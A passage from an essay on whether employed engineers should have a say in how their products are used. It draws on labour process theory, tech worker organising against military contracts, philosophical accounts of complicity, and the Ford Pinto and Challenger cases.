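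Responsible autonomy describes most engineering jobs better than Taylor's instruction cards do. In *Social Production of Technical Work*, Whalley (1986) accordingly treated British engineers as trusted employees. On this view, employers grant engineers freedom in return for reliability. Employers can also withdraw that freedom, which makes it different from the independence of a self-employed craftsman.

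Employers in different countries have tried to secure that reliability in different ways. Meiksins and Smith (1993), in *Organizing Engineering Work*, an article that preceded their 1996 book, compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and Japan. They identified four models, which countries combine:

- In the *craft* model, engineers learn on the job and form the top rank of skilled manual workers.
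- In the *managerial* model, they usually train at university and count as part of management.
- In the *estate* model, formal qualifications sort them into a hierarchy of technical grades.
- In the *corporatist* model, the company plays down differences between occupations and encourages loyalty to the firm as a whole.

Meiksins and Smith concluded that no model was stable. Managers need engineers because they can no longer design the products themselves, but this also makes it hard for them to check that engineers are doing the job properly. Engineers did not win exclusive control over their field in any of the six countries. Under the managerial model, individual engineers can gain influence over the purpose of their work through promotion. But an engineer who rises high enough to help choose the company's customers does so as a manager, and colleagues who are not promoted gain no influence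 as a result.

### Derber on the means and ends of work

The sociologist Charles Derber gave the account that fits engineers best. In work published in 1982 and 1983, he asked whether professionals in general were undergoing *proletarianisation*, or becoming like industrial wage workers, and answered that this could happen in two ways. Technical proletarianisation is the loss of control over the means of work, as in Braverman's machine shop. Ideological proletarianisation is the loss of control over its ends, which Derber described as losing "control over policy and value objectives" (quoted in Rosen 1999, *"Proletarianizing" Lives*). The table applies the distinction to the workers discussed so far.

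| Worker | Who decides how to do the task? | Who decides what it is for? |
|---|---|---|
| Artisan in Channapatna | The artisan | The artisan |
| Machinist before Taylor | Mostly the machinist | The employer |
| Machinist under Taylor | The employer | The employer |
| Employed engineer | Mostly the engineer | The employer |

Derber's argument starts with professionals moving into salaried jobs. By his figures, more than four-fifths of American physicians worked for themselves in 1931, but only about half did in 1980. The share of American lawyers who practised alone fell from 57 per cent in 1951 to 39 per cent in 1970. Their new employers generally left them their technical discretion, but professionals increasingly lost the authority to choose their own projects or clients and to make major decisions about budgets and policy.

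To explain why professionals put up with this, Derber described two ways they adapt. In *desensitisation*, they stop caring about the ends of their work and treat it as purely technical. An engineer working on a missile's guidance system might come to think of it as an interesting problem in control theory. In *co-optation*, they adopt the employer's ends as their own. The same engineer might come to believe that the missile makes the world safer, as the company's executives say. Status, security and privileges at work make both adaptations easier.

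Braverman argued that managers broke up craft knowledge because workers could use it against them. Derber replied that skilled workers threaten an employer only if they see their interests as different from the employer's and organise to pursue them. If they identify with the organisation, their knowledge is useful to it, and the employer can let them keep their skills. Letting professionals decide how to do their work may therefore help employers keep control over its purpose, because professionals who are free to solve problems in their own way have less reason to ask who set the problems.

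Derber offered this last step as a hypothesis. He also considered that professionals' loss of control over the ends of their work might be only the first stage, and that employers might go on to take control of the means as well, as they had with craft workers. If employers did this quickly, he expected the accommodation to break down and professionals to revolt.

### Evidence for Derber's account and its limits

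Derber drew on histories of the professions and employment figures. He pointed to the unionisation of teachers, engineers and some medical staff as a sign that not everybody had adapted. In the 1970s, workers at the British company Lucas Aerospace went further and drew up their own plan for what it should make. But figures on who employs professionals cannot show what happened to their values. In those figures, an engineer who always believed in a strong army looks the same as one whose employer persuaded them of the need for one. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask engineers their views before they joined the company and again some years later.

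Rosen disputes this history, following the sociologist Eliot Freidson in arguing that most professionals were always employees and that none ever worked just as they pleased. Clients often had a stronger claim to control than the professional did. The objection is especially strong for engineers, who have normally been salaried since the profession began and so cannot have lost control over the purpose of their work by becoming employees.

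Rosen also suggests that career prospects may matter as much as control. He imagines two young lawyers, one at a large corporate firm and the other at a company that sells cheap legal services in bulk. Neither chooses clients, and both need a superior's approval for their work. But the corporate lawyer can hope to become a partner and gain a different kind of control over legal work, while the other can only hope to become a manager. Engineers may likewise accept having no say in a project because they expect to have one later. If so, they may still care about the project's purpose, and their acceptance might last only as long as they have a prospect of promotion.

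It is also unclear how many engineers want control over the purpose of their work for its own sake. One statistical analysis of engineers' job satisfaction found that those who wanted more influence over their employer's choice of projects were substantially more dissatisfied than those who did not. Actually having that influence made little separate difference once the analysis accounted for how interesting the work was and what technology the organisation used. Many engineers may therefore want to help choose projects mainly to get interesting work, which a weapons project could provide.

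### Not knowing what the product is for

Derber's desensitised professionals no longer care what their work is for, even though they could find out. Some technical workers do care but cannot find out, partly because of the division of labour. *Engineers in the Working Class*, published in the radical magazine Science for the People, cited a survey of 800 electronics and aerospace engineers around San Francisco who lost their jobs between 1963 and 1965. Of these, 59 per cent felt that their last job had not made full use of their training. The article argued that dividing up tasks had deprived engineers of the satisfaction of following a design through to a physical result. The survey finding concerns unused training rather than this loss of satisfaction, though, and people who have just lost a job may remember it unkindly.

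In a February 2024 article in The Progressive, technology workers made a similar complaint about software. They said employers often did not tell them exactly what they were making, and split the work so that each programmer built one part of a larger product. Google and Amazon employees campaigning against Project Nimbus, their companies' cloud contract with Israel, demanded to know what they were making and to control how others used it.

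Hossam Nasr, who joined Microsoft in 2021 and worked on its cloud computing service, Azure, had a different reason for not knowing. Nasr told the magazine In These Times that this work had been contributing to Israeli military operations in Gaza without Nasr's knowledge (*AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, 2026). Nasr could not have learned this from Azure's code, because the same service can store a retailer's records or an army's. The information was in the company's contracts. In 2018, some Google engineers similarly learned from news reports that their employer was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to help with military intelligence and drone strikes.

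Reuniting conception with execution, as Braverman wanted, would help a programmer who sees only one component, but it would not have helped Nasr, who needed the company to disclose its customers. Such disclosure is the most modest of the five forms of say.

The fullest recent evidence comes from *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), which is based on interviews of about 90 minutes each with 44 people in the United States who had organised technology workers at 28 workplaces. They included engineers, product managers, customer support staff, logistics workers and union staff. Many wanted more influence over company decisions, and some wanted to organise against work that contributed to climate change, policing or war. But most organising efforts put pay and job security first, especially where the workers were in a weak position.

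One data worker had labelled material that may have been used to train AI weapons. "Nobody asked me if it was okay," the worker said. "I should be allowed to take my data back." This is a direct claim over the product, because the worker wanted to take back work already done, not just to refuse the next task.

The interviews also show that people can lose motivation when employers take away the means of work as well as the ends. A data analyst described struggling to stay motivated after losing complex and stimulating work and spending more and more time labelling data for AI systems that would automate the analyst's own job. Another interviewee asked why anyone should give an employer "200%" when the employer could get rid of them at any time. These accounts lend some support to Derber's view that professionals accept having no say over ends partly because they get security and interesting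 work in return.

Sum and colleagues' interviews are good evidence of how organisers explain their demands, but not of what a typical engineer wants. The study was not designed to measure how common these attitudes are. The researchers recruited through social media, a labour conference, an activist group's online chat and the interviewees' own contacts, so they mostly reached people who already thought of themselves as technology workers and organisers. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns. The team also withheld some results that employers might use against unions.

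### Why employers want engineers to care

Companies that rely on responsible autonomy need employees who care about the product, because a manager cannot list every fault that an engineer should look for. In an interview with Sum and colleagues, one engineer said that nearly everyone they had worked with was "motivated to help users and to build good products", and blamed management and greed for the bad results.

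Employers cannot easily confine engineers' concern for their product to its quality. Suppose a company asks an engineer to improve a program that searches video, and to think hard about what its users need. If the users are shoppers looking for a jacket, the engineer thinks about colours and sizes, but if they are analysts choosing targets for an air strike, the engineer has to think about what happens when the program picks out the wrong person. The company needs the engineer to imagine the use in order to build the product well, yet it expects the engineer to have no opinion on whether that use is acceptable.

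A sceptical manager could argue that if companies hire enthusiasts, advertise a mission and grant autonomy because this makes people work harder, then engineers' concern for the product is the result of a management technique. Engineers' objections to a customer would then be a side effect of the company's motivation policy and have no authority of their own.

The data worker who wanted to take back the labels had little autonomy, and the contract workers who objected to labelling photographs of people undressed in their homes presumably had little either. If responsible autonomy created the concern, workers under close control should seldom show it. These cases are too few to show how often the concern arises, but they suggest it can arise without much help from management.

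Company influence is more plausible where employees appeal to the company's own values. Sum and colleagues found that workers used unions to hold employers to the values they had publicly claimed, especially at organisations with a social mission. One interviewee's company had supported abortion rights. After another firm acquired it, and after the Supreme Court ended federal protection for abortion in 2022, the company stopped supporting employees who had to travel to another state for care. Such workers may well have learned their standards from the company, but they kept applying those standards after the company abandoned them. Derber's idea of co-optation overlooks that employees who sincerely adopt their employer's stated ends can become its critics when it pursues different ones.

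Engineers may be right to be concerned even if their company instilled the concern. Hospitals train nurses to care about patients, and that training does not make a nurse wrong when she reports a dangerous ward. But the origin of a feeling does affect how much it can prove. If an engineer would have grown just as fond of any other product the company assigned, that fondness is not evidence about this one. The engineer's objection then needs reasons that someone without that fondness could assess, such as who is likely to get hurt.

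If the company's influence discredits engineers who object, as the manager argues, it equally discredits those who are content. Microsoft could not then cite the silence of most of its engineers as a sign that they approved of its military contracts.

### Losing control and being entitled to it

Labour process theory can explain why engineers have so little say over the ends of their work, but it does not show that they should have more. Saying that they *lost* control implies that they once had it, and Rosen's objection suggests that most engineers never did. Some earlier craftsmen did choose their products and customers, but that was because they owned their workshops, and skill alone did not give wage-earning machinists the same choice.

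People can also trade away control. According to The Progressive, the United Auto Workers, the American car workers' union, made a deal in 1950 to stay out of "management rights", meaning decisions about what to make, where and how. Engineers make a similar trade, usually without a union, when they accept a salary to work on whatever the company chooses.

A Marxist would reply that people who must sell their labour to live do not agree to such terms freely. This reply has more force for some workers than for others. One contractor, a single parent, told Sum and colleagues of being stuck in a job at $19 an hour. An engineer with several offers is much freer to turn one down, although some of the engineers interviewed had been out of work for over a year. The reply also depends on a moral judgment about when a bargain is fair, which cannot be derived from a history of how employers gained control.

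If the reply succeeds, it also supports a different demand from the one engineers usually make. Braverman wanted all workers to learn enough science and engineering to run industry together, not to give engineers a special voice. This would end the engineers' monopoly on design as well as the managers' monopoly on control. If such a workforce voted on a military contract, each engineer who had built the product would have one vote, the same as each colleague who wanted the army's business.

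## When a maker shares responsibility for what others do with the product

Labour process theory explains why engineers seldom decide what their products are for, but people can be responsible for outcomes they did not decide. The third step in the argument for giving engineers a say is that makers who feel responsible for a use are in fact responsible for it. An employer's orders complicate the question, so it is easier to begin with self-employed makers who choose their customers. If these makers share no responsibility for what their customers do, employed engineers probably share none either.

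Davis (2010) distinguishes at least nine meanings of "responsible" in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, a paper on the professional responsibility of engineers. A storm is responsible for a flood because it caused the flood, and a person can be responsible for a debt because they have to pay it. The argument that engineers should have a say in how their work is used requires moral responsibility, for which philosophers usually set three conditions: the person must have contributed to the outcome, known or been able to foresee that they were doing so, and been able to act otherwise.

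### Two engineers and one weapon

Suppose an engineer writes an image library, a package of ready-made code that sharpens pictures and picks out the objects in them. Anyone can download it, and people use it to sort holiday photographs, inspect fruit and read X-rays. Another engineer adapts the library for an armed drone, so that the software ranks the people in the camera's view as targets. He sells the result to an army, having read in the newspapers that it has attacked civilians before. A commander then uses the drone to kill a group of people he knows are refugees.

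Nobody forced either engineer to do the work, so both could have acted otherwise. It is less obvious that both contributed to the deaths, because the army could have used a different library. Under the usual legal test, a person contributes to an outcome only if it would not have happened without their action, and by that test the library engineer seems to have contributed nothing.

The test has a known flaw, which the encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* illustrates with two hunters who independently shoot a third through the heart at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed the victim, so by this test neither hunter caused the death. Some legal theorists therefore ask whether an action was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Each bullet meets this condition, and so does the library. The drone, the targeting code, the library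 and the commander's order were together enough to kill the refugees, and that set would not have been enough without the library.

Passing this test does not prove much, since the company that refined the drone's fuel passes it too. The two engineers differ more in what they knew. The targeting engineer knew what the software was for and what kind of army was buying it, while the library engineer had never heard of the drone.

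### The user's free choice

Even the targeting engineer can point out that the commander chose to kill the refugees. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this defence its standard form in a 1959 book. They argued that a person who creates a situation is normally not responsible for harm that someone else causes by exploiting it through a "free, deliberate, and informed" act, unless the two are acting together. Lawyers call the later act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act.

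*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) describes the case of Kennedy, who prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man. The man injected himself and died. Britain's highest court endorsed the principle that informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions, and held that Kennedy had therefore not caused the man to inject himself. A maker could likewise argue that supplying a product is not the same as using it.

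This defence works better for the library engineer than for the targeting engineer. Hart and Honoré made an exception for people who act in concert, which fairly describes an engineer who adapts software to an army's requirements. Under the law's separate rules for accomplices, someone who knowingly helps another person commit a crime can also be guilty of it.

Courts do not apply the principle consistently either. When a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots back and kills the hostage, a court can hold the gunman responsible for the death, even though the officer fired deliberately. *Causation in the Law* suggests that such exceptions exist because people bear more of the risk when they give others a reason to act than when they merely give them an opportunity. The gunman gave the officer a reason to shoot, while the two engineers gave the commander only an opportunity,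 because he already had his reasons for killing refugees.

Ordinary people seem to think about causes much as Hart and Honoré did. They tend to pick out free choices and abnormal events as causes and treat everything else as background. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for both tendencies in experimental psychology. A popular image library is like the oxygen in a burning room, which the fire needed but nobody would name as its cause. These experiments show how people select causes, but they don't show whether people are right to excuse everyone in the background.

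Makers can therefore reasonably deny that they caused what a free and informed user did. But they may still be *complicit*, meaning responsible for contributing to someone else's wrongdoing.

### Joining in

The philosopher Christopher Kutz developed his account of complicity from the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 1,000 aircraft carrying 8,000 airmen took part, according to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a report of one of his talks. The firestorm would have killed as many people if one aircraft had stayed behind, so no individual airman made a difference. If responsibility requires making a difference, none of them was responsible for the deaths.

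Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, argues that someone who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong is accountable for it in some form, regardless of how much difference they made. Taking part requires a *participatory intention*, his term for the intention to do one's share of something people are doing together. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, explains this with Kutz's example of a picnic. One friend buys wine and another buys cheese, and each purchase makes sense only as part of the shared plan. Both friends can say that they made the picnic together, though neither can claim to have made it alone.

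The targeting engineer has joined a project of this kind, since ranking people as targets has no point unless somebody means to attack them. He could still say that he joined the country's defence, not the killing of refugees. Kutz discusses a similar evasion by an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz holds that this engineer is complicit, even if he is sceptical of the company's aims, because he keeps working with it. He also imagines Miriam, a pacifist whose university research is likely to end up in weapons and who says that she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks she could not psychologically sustain this view of herself, given what she does.

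Pauer-Studer replies that some people deceive themselves easily, and proposes asking instead whether the person's description of their role is coherent. The targeting engineer fails that test if he says he only sorts images, because to know whether he has sorted them well, he has to know that the army wants to find people to attack.

Kutz's principle does not apply to the library engineer, because she has not joined the army's project. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) would extend the principle to people who participate knowingly without intending the collective result. That might include a supplier who regularly deals with the army, but publishing code for anyone to use hardly counts as participating in everything people do with it.

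### Contributing by degrees

Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that a person can be complicit in a wrong without joining in. The book draws on experience of delivering emergency medical aid in conflict zones. They require that the person voluntarily contribute to somebody else's wrong and know about both the contribution and the wrong, though ignorance is no excuse if the person could and should have found out. People who share the wrongdoer's purpose are more to blame, but complicity does not require sharing it.

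Lepora and Goodin also grade contributions. Their main measure, *centrality*, is the share of the likely routes to the wrong that would require the contribution. Suppose that if the army attacks the refugees, there is a 60 per cent chance it will use this targeting software, a 30 per cent chance it will use a rival's, and a 10 per cent chance it will use artillery. The targeting engineer's contribution then has a centrality of 0.6. If there was an even chance that he would have built the software on a different library, the centrality of the library he used is half that, or 0.3. The table compares the two engineers on this measure and the others.

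| Measure | Library engineer | Targeting engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Closeness to the wrong | Others must still adapt the code, buy the drone and fire | The army must still fire |
| Reversibility | Cannot recall copies already downloaded | May be able to withhold updates and repairs |
| Part in the plan | None | Works to the army's plan |
| Knowledge | Somebody, somewhere, may misuse the library | This army has attacked civilians |
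| Shared purpose | None | Wants a weapon that works, but not dead refugees |

The targeting engineer comes out worse on most of these measures, but not on reversibility. Lepora and Goodin give more weight to an irreversible contribution, even one early in the chain of events, so someone has reason to think hard before releasing code that nobody can take back.

They combine the measures in a formula, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out as follows:

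Blameworthiness = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The responsibility score depends on whether the person acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, what they were contributing to. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1 and killing refugees scores 1 for badness. If the targeting engineer scores 0.9 for responsibility, 0.5 for contribution and 0 for shared purpose, the engineer's blame is 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45. The library engineer could not have known about the drone, so her responsibility and blame are both 0, however useful the library was. If she then learns about the drone and keeps helping its builders fix faults, she might score 0.9 for responsibility and 0.1 for contribution, which gives 0.09.

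These scores are invented, and nobody could measure them precisely. The formula is still useful because it shows that excusable ignorance removes blame altogether, while a small contribution only reduces it. But it seems wrong to leave badness out of the second bracket, because sharing the purpose of a petty fraud then adds as much blame as sharing the purpose of a massacre, unless the score for purpose already allows for the difference.

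*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* applies their categories to two cases much like those of the two engineers. A researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm contributes to later harm but may not be to blame for it. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are more than complicit, because they commit the wrong jointly with the regime. Whether the targeting engineer belongs with the consultants depends on how far he adopted the army's plan as his own. If he supplied a weapon for general use and the commander alone decided to use it against refugees, he is probably an accomplice rather than a joint wrongdoer.

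### Where the accounts part

Kutz agrees with Lepora and Goodin that the targeting engineer shares responsibility and that the library engineer does not, as long as she doesn't know about the drone. If she found out and kept helping, Lepora and Goodin would call her slightly complicit because she would be knowingly contributing to a wrong. But Kutz would call her complicit only if she had joined the army's project, which is harder to show if she answers every user's questions the same way.

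Philosophers also disagree about contributions that turn out to have no effect. Suppose the targeting software crashes on the day and the commander picks out the refugees by eye. For Kutz, the engineer is still accountable if the killing was part of a project he had joined. Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution by what people could have expected beforehand, so the engineer's still counts. Gardner (2007) disagrees with both, arguing in *Complicity and Causality* that accomplices make their difference through the main wrongdoer, so someone whose help had no effect has only attempted to be an accomplice. On this view, the attempt may be wrong in itself, but the engineer does not answer for the deaths.

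Gardner's distinction matters in deciding whom to punish or who owes compensation. It matters less for engineers' claim to a say, because they want that say before the product goes into use, when nobody knows whether the software will crash.

The example also assumes that the product's use is wrong, which people often dispute in real cases. A person can be complicit only in a wrong, and almost everyone agrees that killing refugees is wrong. But the employees who opposed Microsoft's bid for the Pentagon's JEDI contract and the executives who defended it disagreed about whether supplying the American military was wrong at all, and no theory of complicity can settle that. If the executives were right, there was nothing for the engineers to be complicit in.

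In 1983, the philosopher Kenneth Alpern argued that everyone should take due care to avoid contributing to serious harm to others, whether or not anyone does wrong in causing it. People should take more care if they could contribute to greater harm or play a more critical part in it. Due care means finding out what harm one's actions may do, taking precautions, and being willing to make sacrifices to reduce the risk. Alpern applied this principle to engineers because their designs can hurt many people, not because of any special code for their profession.

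His principle covers accidents as well as crimes. The targeting engineer would have to worry about software that mistakes a farmer's rake for a rifle, even if the army had never deliberately attacked a civilian. The library engineer would also have to do more under this principle than under the complicity accounts. She plays a small part in any one harm, but an error in a library that thousands of programs rely on could do damage in all of them. She therefore has a reason to guard against flaws and likely abuses, though she cannot investigate every user.

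### "Someone else will do it"

Makers often reply that refusing would be pointless because somebody else would do the work. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example in 1973. George is a chemist with poor health, small children and little chance of finding work. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the research will go on without him. If he refuses, the job would go to a chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the work forward faster.

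If only outcomes matter, George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams thought George would probably be right to refuse. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as distinct from what other people do. A theory that requires George to set his convictions aside whenever doing so would produce better outcomes attacks his integrity by cutting him off from the commitments his life is built on.

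Gardner's answer is more conditional. He considers an arms dealer who says that others would make the same sales, and holds that the dealer must still justify his own. The dealer could do so by showing that his sales prevent worse ones by other people, but only if that is why he makes them. By the same reasoning, George could cite the keener chemist to justify taking the job if he took it to keep that chemist out and slow the research down, but not if he took it for the salary.

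Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, is more sympathetic to the idea that outcomes decide the matter. He holds that an action is not wrong if it truly makes no difference once all its effects are counted, but he thinks people are too quick to assume that their own actions make none. He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. When the bandits begin to have moral doubts, each instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that a person who contributes imperceptibly to a noticeable harm is responsible for a share of it. By this reasoning, an engineer cannot dismiss a contribution to a weapon's accuracy because the improvement is too small to notice.

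The bandit example does not settle George's case, because George is replaceable. If one bandit stayed at home and another took his place, the villagers would be just as hungry. Glover answers such cases by looking at side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons research can do something more useful, while whoever takes the job might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing on principle may make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to keep up a pretence for years, and the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of life.

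Glover admits that these effects may not outweigh the salary for a scientist with a large family, no influence and no other offers, which is roughly George's position. If Glover is right, whether an engineer should refuse depends partly on facts about the labour market, such as how long the employer would take to find someone as good.

Kutz thinks that being replaceable has no bearing on whether a person is accountable. Lepora and Goodin think it lowers the centrality of a contribution but doesn't remove it, since the person's work was still needed in some of the likely ways the wrong could have come about. The library engineer is easier to replace than the targeting engineer, so her score is lower. None of these writers thinks that an engineer who goes ahead can escape responsibility just by naming somebody else who was willing to do the work.

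### Wiener's refusal

The mathematician Norbert Wiener faced a question like George's after the Second World War. A scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused in a letter that he allowed the *Atlantic Monthly* to publish as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information is not necessarily innocent. He expected guided missiles to be used only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. Since he did not want to take part in that, he had to take responsibility for whom he told about his ideas.

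Wiener's reasoning closely follows the conditions of responsibility. He foresaw a use, thought it was wrong, saw that his help would contribute to it, and was free to withhold that help. He also dealt with the objection that he was replaceable. He admitted that refusing this request was only a formal protest, because the paper belonged to the government, which could hand it over without him. But he was glad of the chance to raise the issue in public, the kind of side effect Glover would later describe. He also said he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". That refusal could make more of a difference, because the government did not already have the work.

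In *Pure Science*, an article in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's refusal honourable but of limited use, and thought that some of the critics had lower moral standards than Wiener but better logic. The criticism is fair if Wiener meant to stop the missiles, but his main purpose was to avoid taking part, and he could do that alone.

Wiener's prediction was less successful. He wrote that guided missiles could not protect civilians at all, but armies have since used them to shoot down bombers and incoming missiles. He missed one of their main uses even though he knew the technology as well as almost anyone and was considering only a single type of weapon.

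### General-purpose products

Foreseeing uses is harder still for someone who makes a general-purpose product. Suppose 100,000 people download the image library and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong with it. On average ten will, and the probability that at least one will is above 99.99 per cent. The library engineer can therefore be almost certain that somebody will misuse her work, even though she has no reason to suspect any particular user.

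The library engineer cannot say that misuse was unforeseeable, but she could have ruled it out only by withholding the library from everybody, including about 99,990 people who would do nothing seriously wrong with it. *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law* describes a similar problem for companies that lawfully sell generic goods, such as computer technology, to buyers who then violate human rights. International criminal law has not settled when such a sale becomes complicity. The article proposes weighing the harm that the assistance does against its benefits to society. By that test, the library engineer has a strong defence. The targeting engineer's defence is weaker because his software has little use except choosing targets, so any benefit must come from the army's legitimate operations.

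The engineers also differ in how much they could have found out. The targeting engineer has one customer and can read about its record in an afternoon. Nobody could expect the library engineer to investigate 100,000 strangers, so her ignorance is not culpable in Lepora and Goodin's sense. But a user might write to ask how to recognise people on foot from a drone at night. The user could be a mountain rescue team or a weapons company, and she could easily ask which. If she helps without asking, she can no longer blame her ignorance on the number of users.

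How well a maker can foresee the uses of a product depends as much on how it reaches its users as on how general it is. Cloud computing is at least as general as an image library, but a company that sells it under contract knows the customer's name and often the purpose. The Microsoft employees who wrote about JEDI could foresee that the Pentagon would use the service for military work, because the contract was for that work. They could not foresee each operation, and some might be harmless or good. If they had any responsibility, it was for supplying an organisation whose general purposes they knew.

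### Attachment and regret

None of these conditions depends on how makers feel about the product. Suppose the library engineer is devoted to her code, while the targeting engineer dislikes his and wrote it only for the money. If they swapped feelings, their contributions, knowledge and alternatives would stay the same, and so would their responsibility. The nearest thing to a feeling in any of the accounts is shared purpose, but that concerns the wrongdoer's aim, not the product, and an engineer can be proud of a drone's accuracy while being horrified by what the commander aimed it at.

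The conditions also do not require anyone to have made anything. A broker who arranged the sale knowing the army's record, or an instructor who trained the drone's pilots, may be as complicit as the targeting engineer. Making a product is often an important way of contributing to its use, but it has no special status.

Attachment may still help makers notice a responsibility they have on other grounds. Someone who cares what becomes of a product is more likely to follow the news about it and learn of a misuse early. That knowledge can make them responsible for what they do next. But a maker's lack of interest is no excuse if they should have known anyway. The third step of the argument therefore holds for some makers and fails for others. The targeting engineer would be right to feel responsible for the refugees' deaths, while the library engineer would have nothing to blame herself for before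 she heard of the drone.

It would nevertheless be strange if she learned about the deaths and felt no more than any other newspaper reader. In later work on moral luck, Williams described a feeling that may fit her case, which he called *agent-regret*. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will try to comfort him by telling him, rightly, that he is not to blame, but they would think less of him if he accepted this too quickly. His regret differs from a bystander's because he was the one who did it, and it may lead him to want to make amends even though he did nothing wrong.

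Kutz takes a partly similar view of the airmen who bombed Dresden. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* argues that an airman who made no difference to the number of deaths still has a lasting moral connection to them that someone at home in Iowa lacks. This connection calls for regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps for active support for peace with Germany. But the airmen took part intentionally, so their connection to the deaths is stronger than the library engineer's.

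The lorry driver is an imperfect model for the library engineer too. His lorry struck the child without anyone else's decision intervening, but the library harmed the refugees only because a commander chose to kill them. If everyone who contributed to a harm should feel agent-regret, so should the people who refined the drone's fuel. Agent-regret probably weakens as more people's choices come between the action and the harm, and the engineer's may be close to the point where it is hard to tell from ordinary sorrow.

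Having made the product has some importance for agent-regret, which depends on what a person did and not on whether they were at fault. But agent-regret does not require attachment, and the driver can feel it without caring about his lorry. It also concerns harm that has already happened, while engineers who ask for a say want to influence what happens next. The driver may want to visit the child's family or pay for the funeral, but his regret does not entitle him to set rules for future driving, such as the speed limit.

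## What responsibility remains when managers make the decision

The two engineers in the drone example worked for themselves. The targeting engineer chose to sell his software to an army and could have refused. Suppose he works for a defence company instead. A sales manager signs the contract, the company owns the code, and nobody has told the engineer which army is buying it. His work still contributes as much to the refugees' deaths, but he no longer decides who gets the software, and he lacks most of the information he would need to object.

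On one common view, when managers make the decision, an employee owes the company good work and honest warnings, and the managers are responsible for how they use both. The best-known argument for this view is about a car.

### Ford's engineers and the fuel tank

In August 1978, three teenagers died in Indiana after a van hit their Ford Pinto from behind and the car caught fire. Ford had put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a collision could rupture it. The state prosecuted the company for reckless homicide, which required proving that Ford had consciously disregarded the danger and departed substantially from acceptable standards. A jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

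The following year, the philosopher Richard De George asked what Ford's engineers should have done. He objected to a new myth of the engineer as a moral hero who must save the public from his employer. De George thought engineers in large corporations should do competent work and tell their managers about dangers, but that it was not usually their role to set policy or decide how much risk is acceptable.

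A calculation that Ford sent to American regulators in 1973 helps to show why he separated these tasks. It concerned fuel leaks in cars that roll over, not the Pinto's tank in particular. Ford estimated that an $11 modification to 12.5 million cars and light trucks would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles:

Cost = 12.5 million × $11 = $137.5 million

Benefit = (180 × $200,000) + (180 × $67,000) + (2,100 × $700) = $49.5 million

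Engineers can estimate the price of a part and the number of fires it will prevent, but they have no special knowledge of whether a life is worth $200,000. If Ford had valued a life at more than about $690,000, the benefits would have exceeded the cost. Ford could not have learned from crash tests which value was right.

Ford could make almost any car safer by making it heavier or more expensive, and buyers disagree about how much safety they want to pay for. If every engineer could delay a car until it met their own standard, the most cautious engineer would decide for everyone. Managers have to weigh safety against price and competition, and courts and regulators can hold them accountable for the result. A public that expects heroism from engineers may also be too forgiving of the company that made it necessary.

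De George was writing about safety, the subject on which engineers have the most authority. If they should not decide how much risk is acceptable in a fuel tank, they have an even weaker claim to decide which army may buy a piece of software, since they probably know no more about foreign policy than the sales manager does.

Samuel Florman, an American civil engineer and essayist, had made a related argument in *Harper's Magazine* in 1978. He thought it unwise to rely on engineers' consciences to protect the public, because conscientious engineers disagree. One may consider nuclear power reckless while another thinks it the cleanest way to make electricity. Florman wanted laws and regulations to settle such questions, so that the public's decision would not depend on the private morality of individual engineers.

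This is a good argument against giving engineers a veto over what a legislature has approved. It is weaker against engineers who only refuse to take part, since they don't override the decision. It also assumes that the public has decided. But the law often permits a company to sell to many different customers and leaves the choice to its executives, whose moral views are as private as the engineers'.

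### The engineer's hat

The philosopher Michael Davis drew a different lesson from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* reprints part of his 1991 article about the night before the launch. Robert Lund was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. The forecast was for temperatures close to freezing, and Lund worried about the O-rings, the seals between the segments of each booster. They had eroded most on the coldest previous launch, and Thiokol had done almost no tests below 40°F (4°C). His engineers unanimously recommended against launching, and he agreed.

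NASA would not launch without Thiokol's approval, but it was behind schedule and wanted to go ahead. According to *Engineering practice and engineering ethics*, Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and NASA managers objected that this amounted to setting new launch criteria on the eve of the flight. Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, then asked him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and Lund changed his mind. An O-ring failed during lift-off the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

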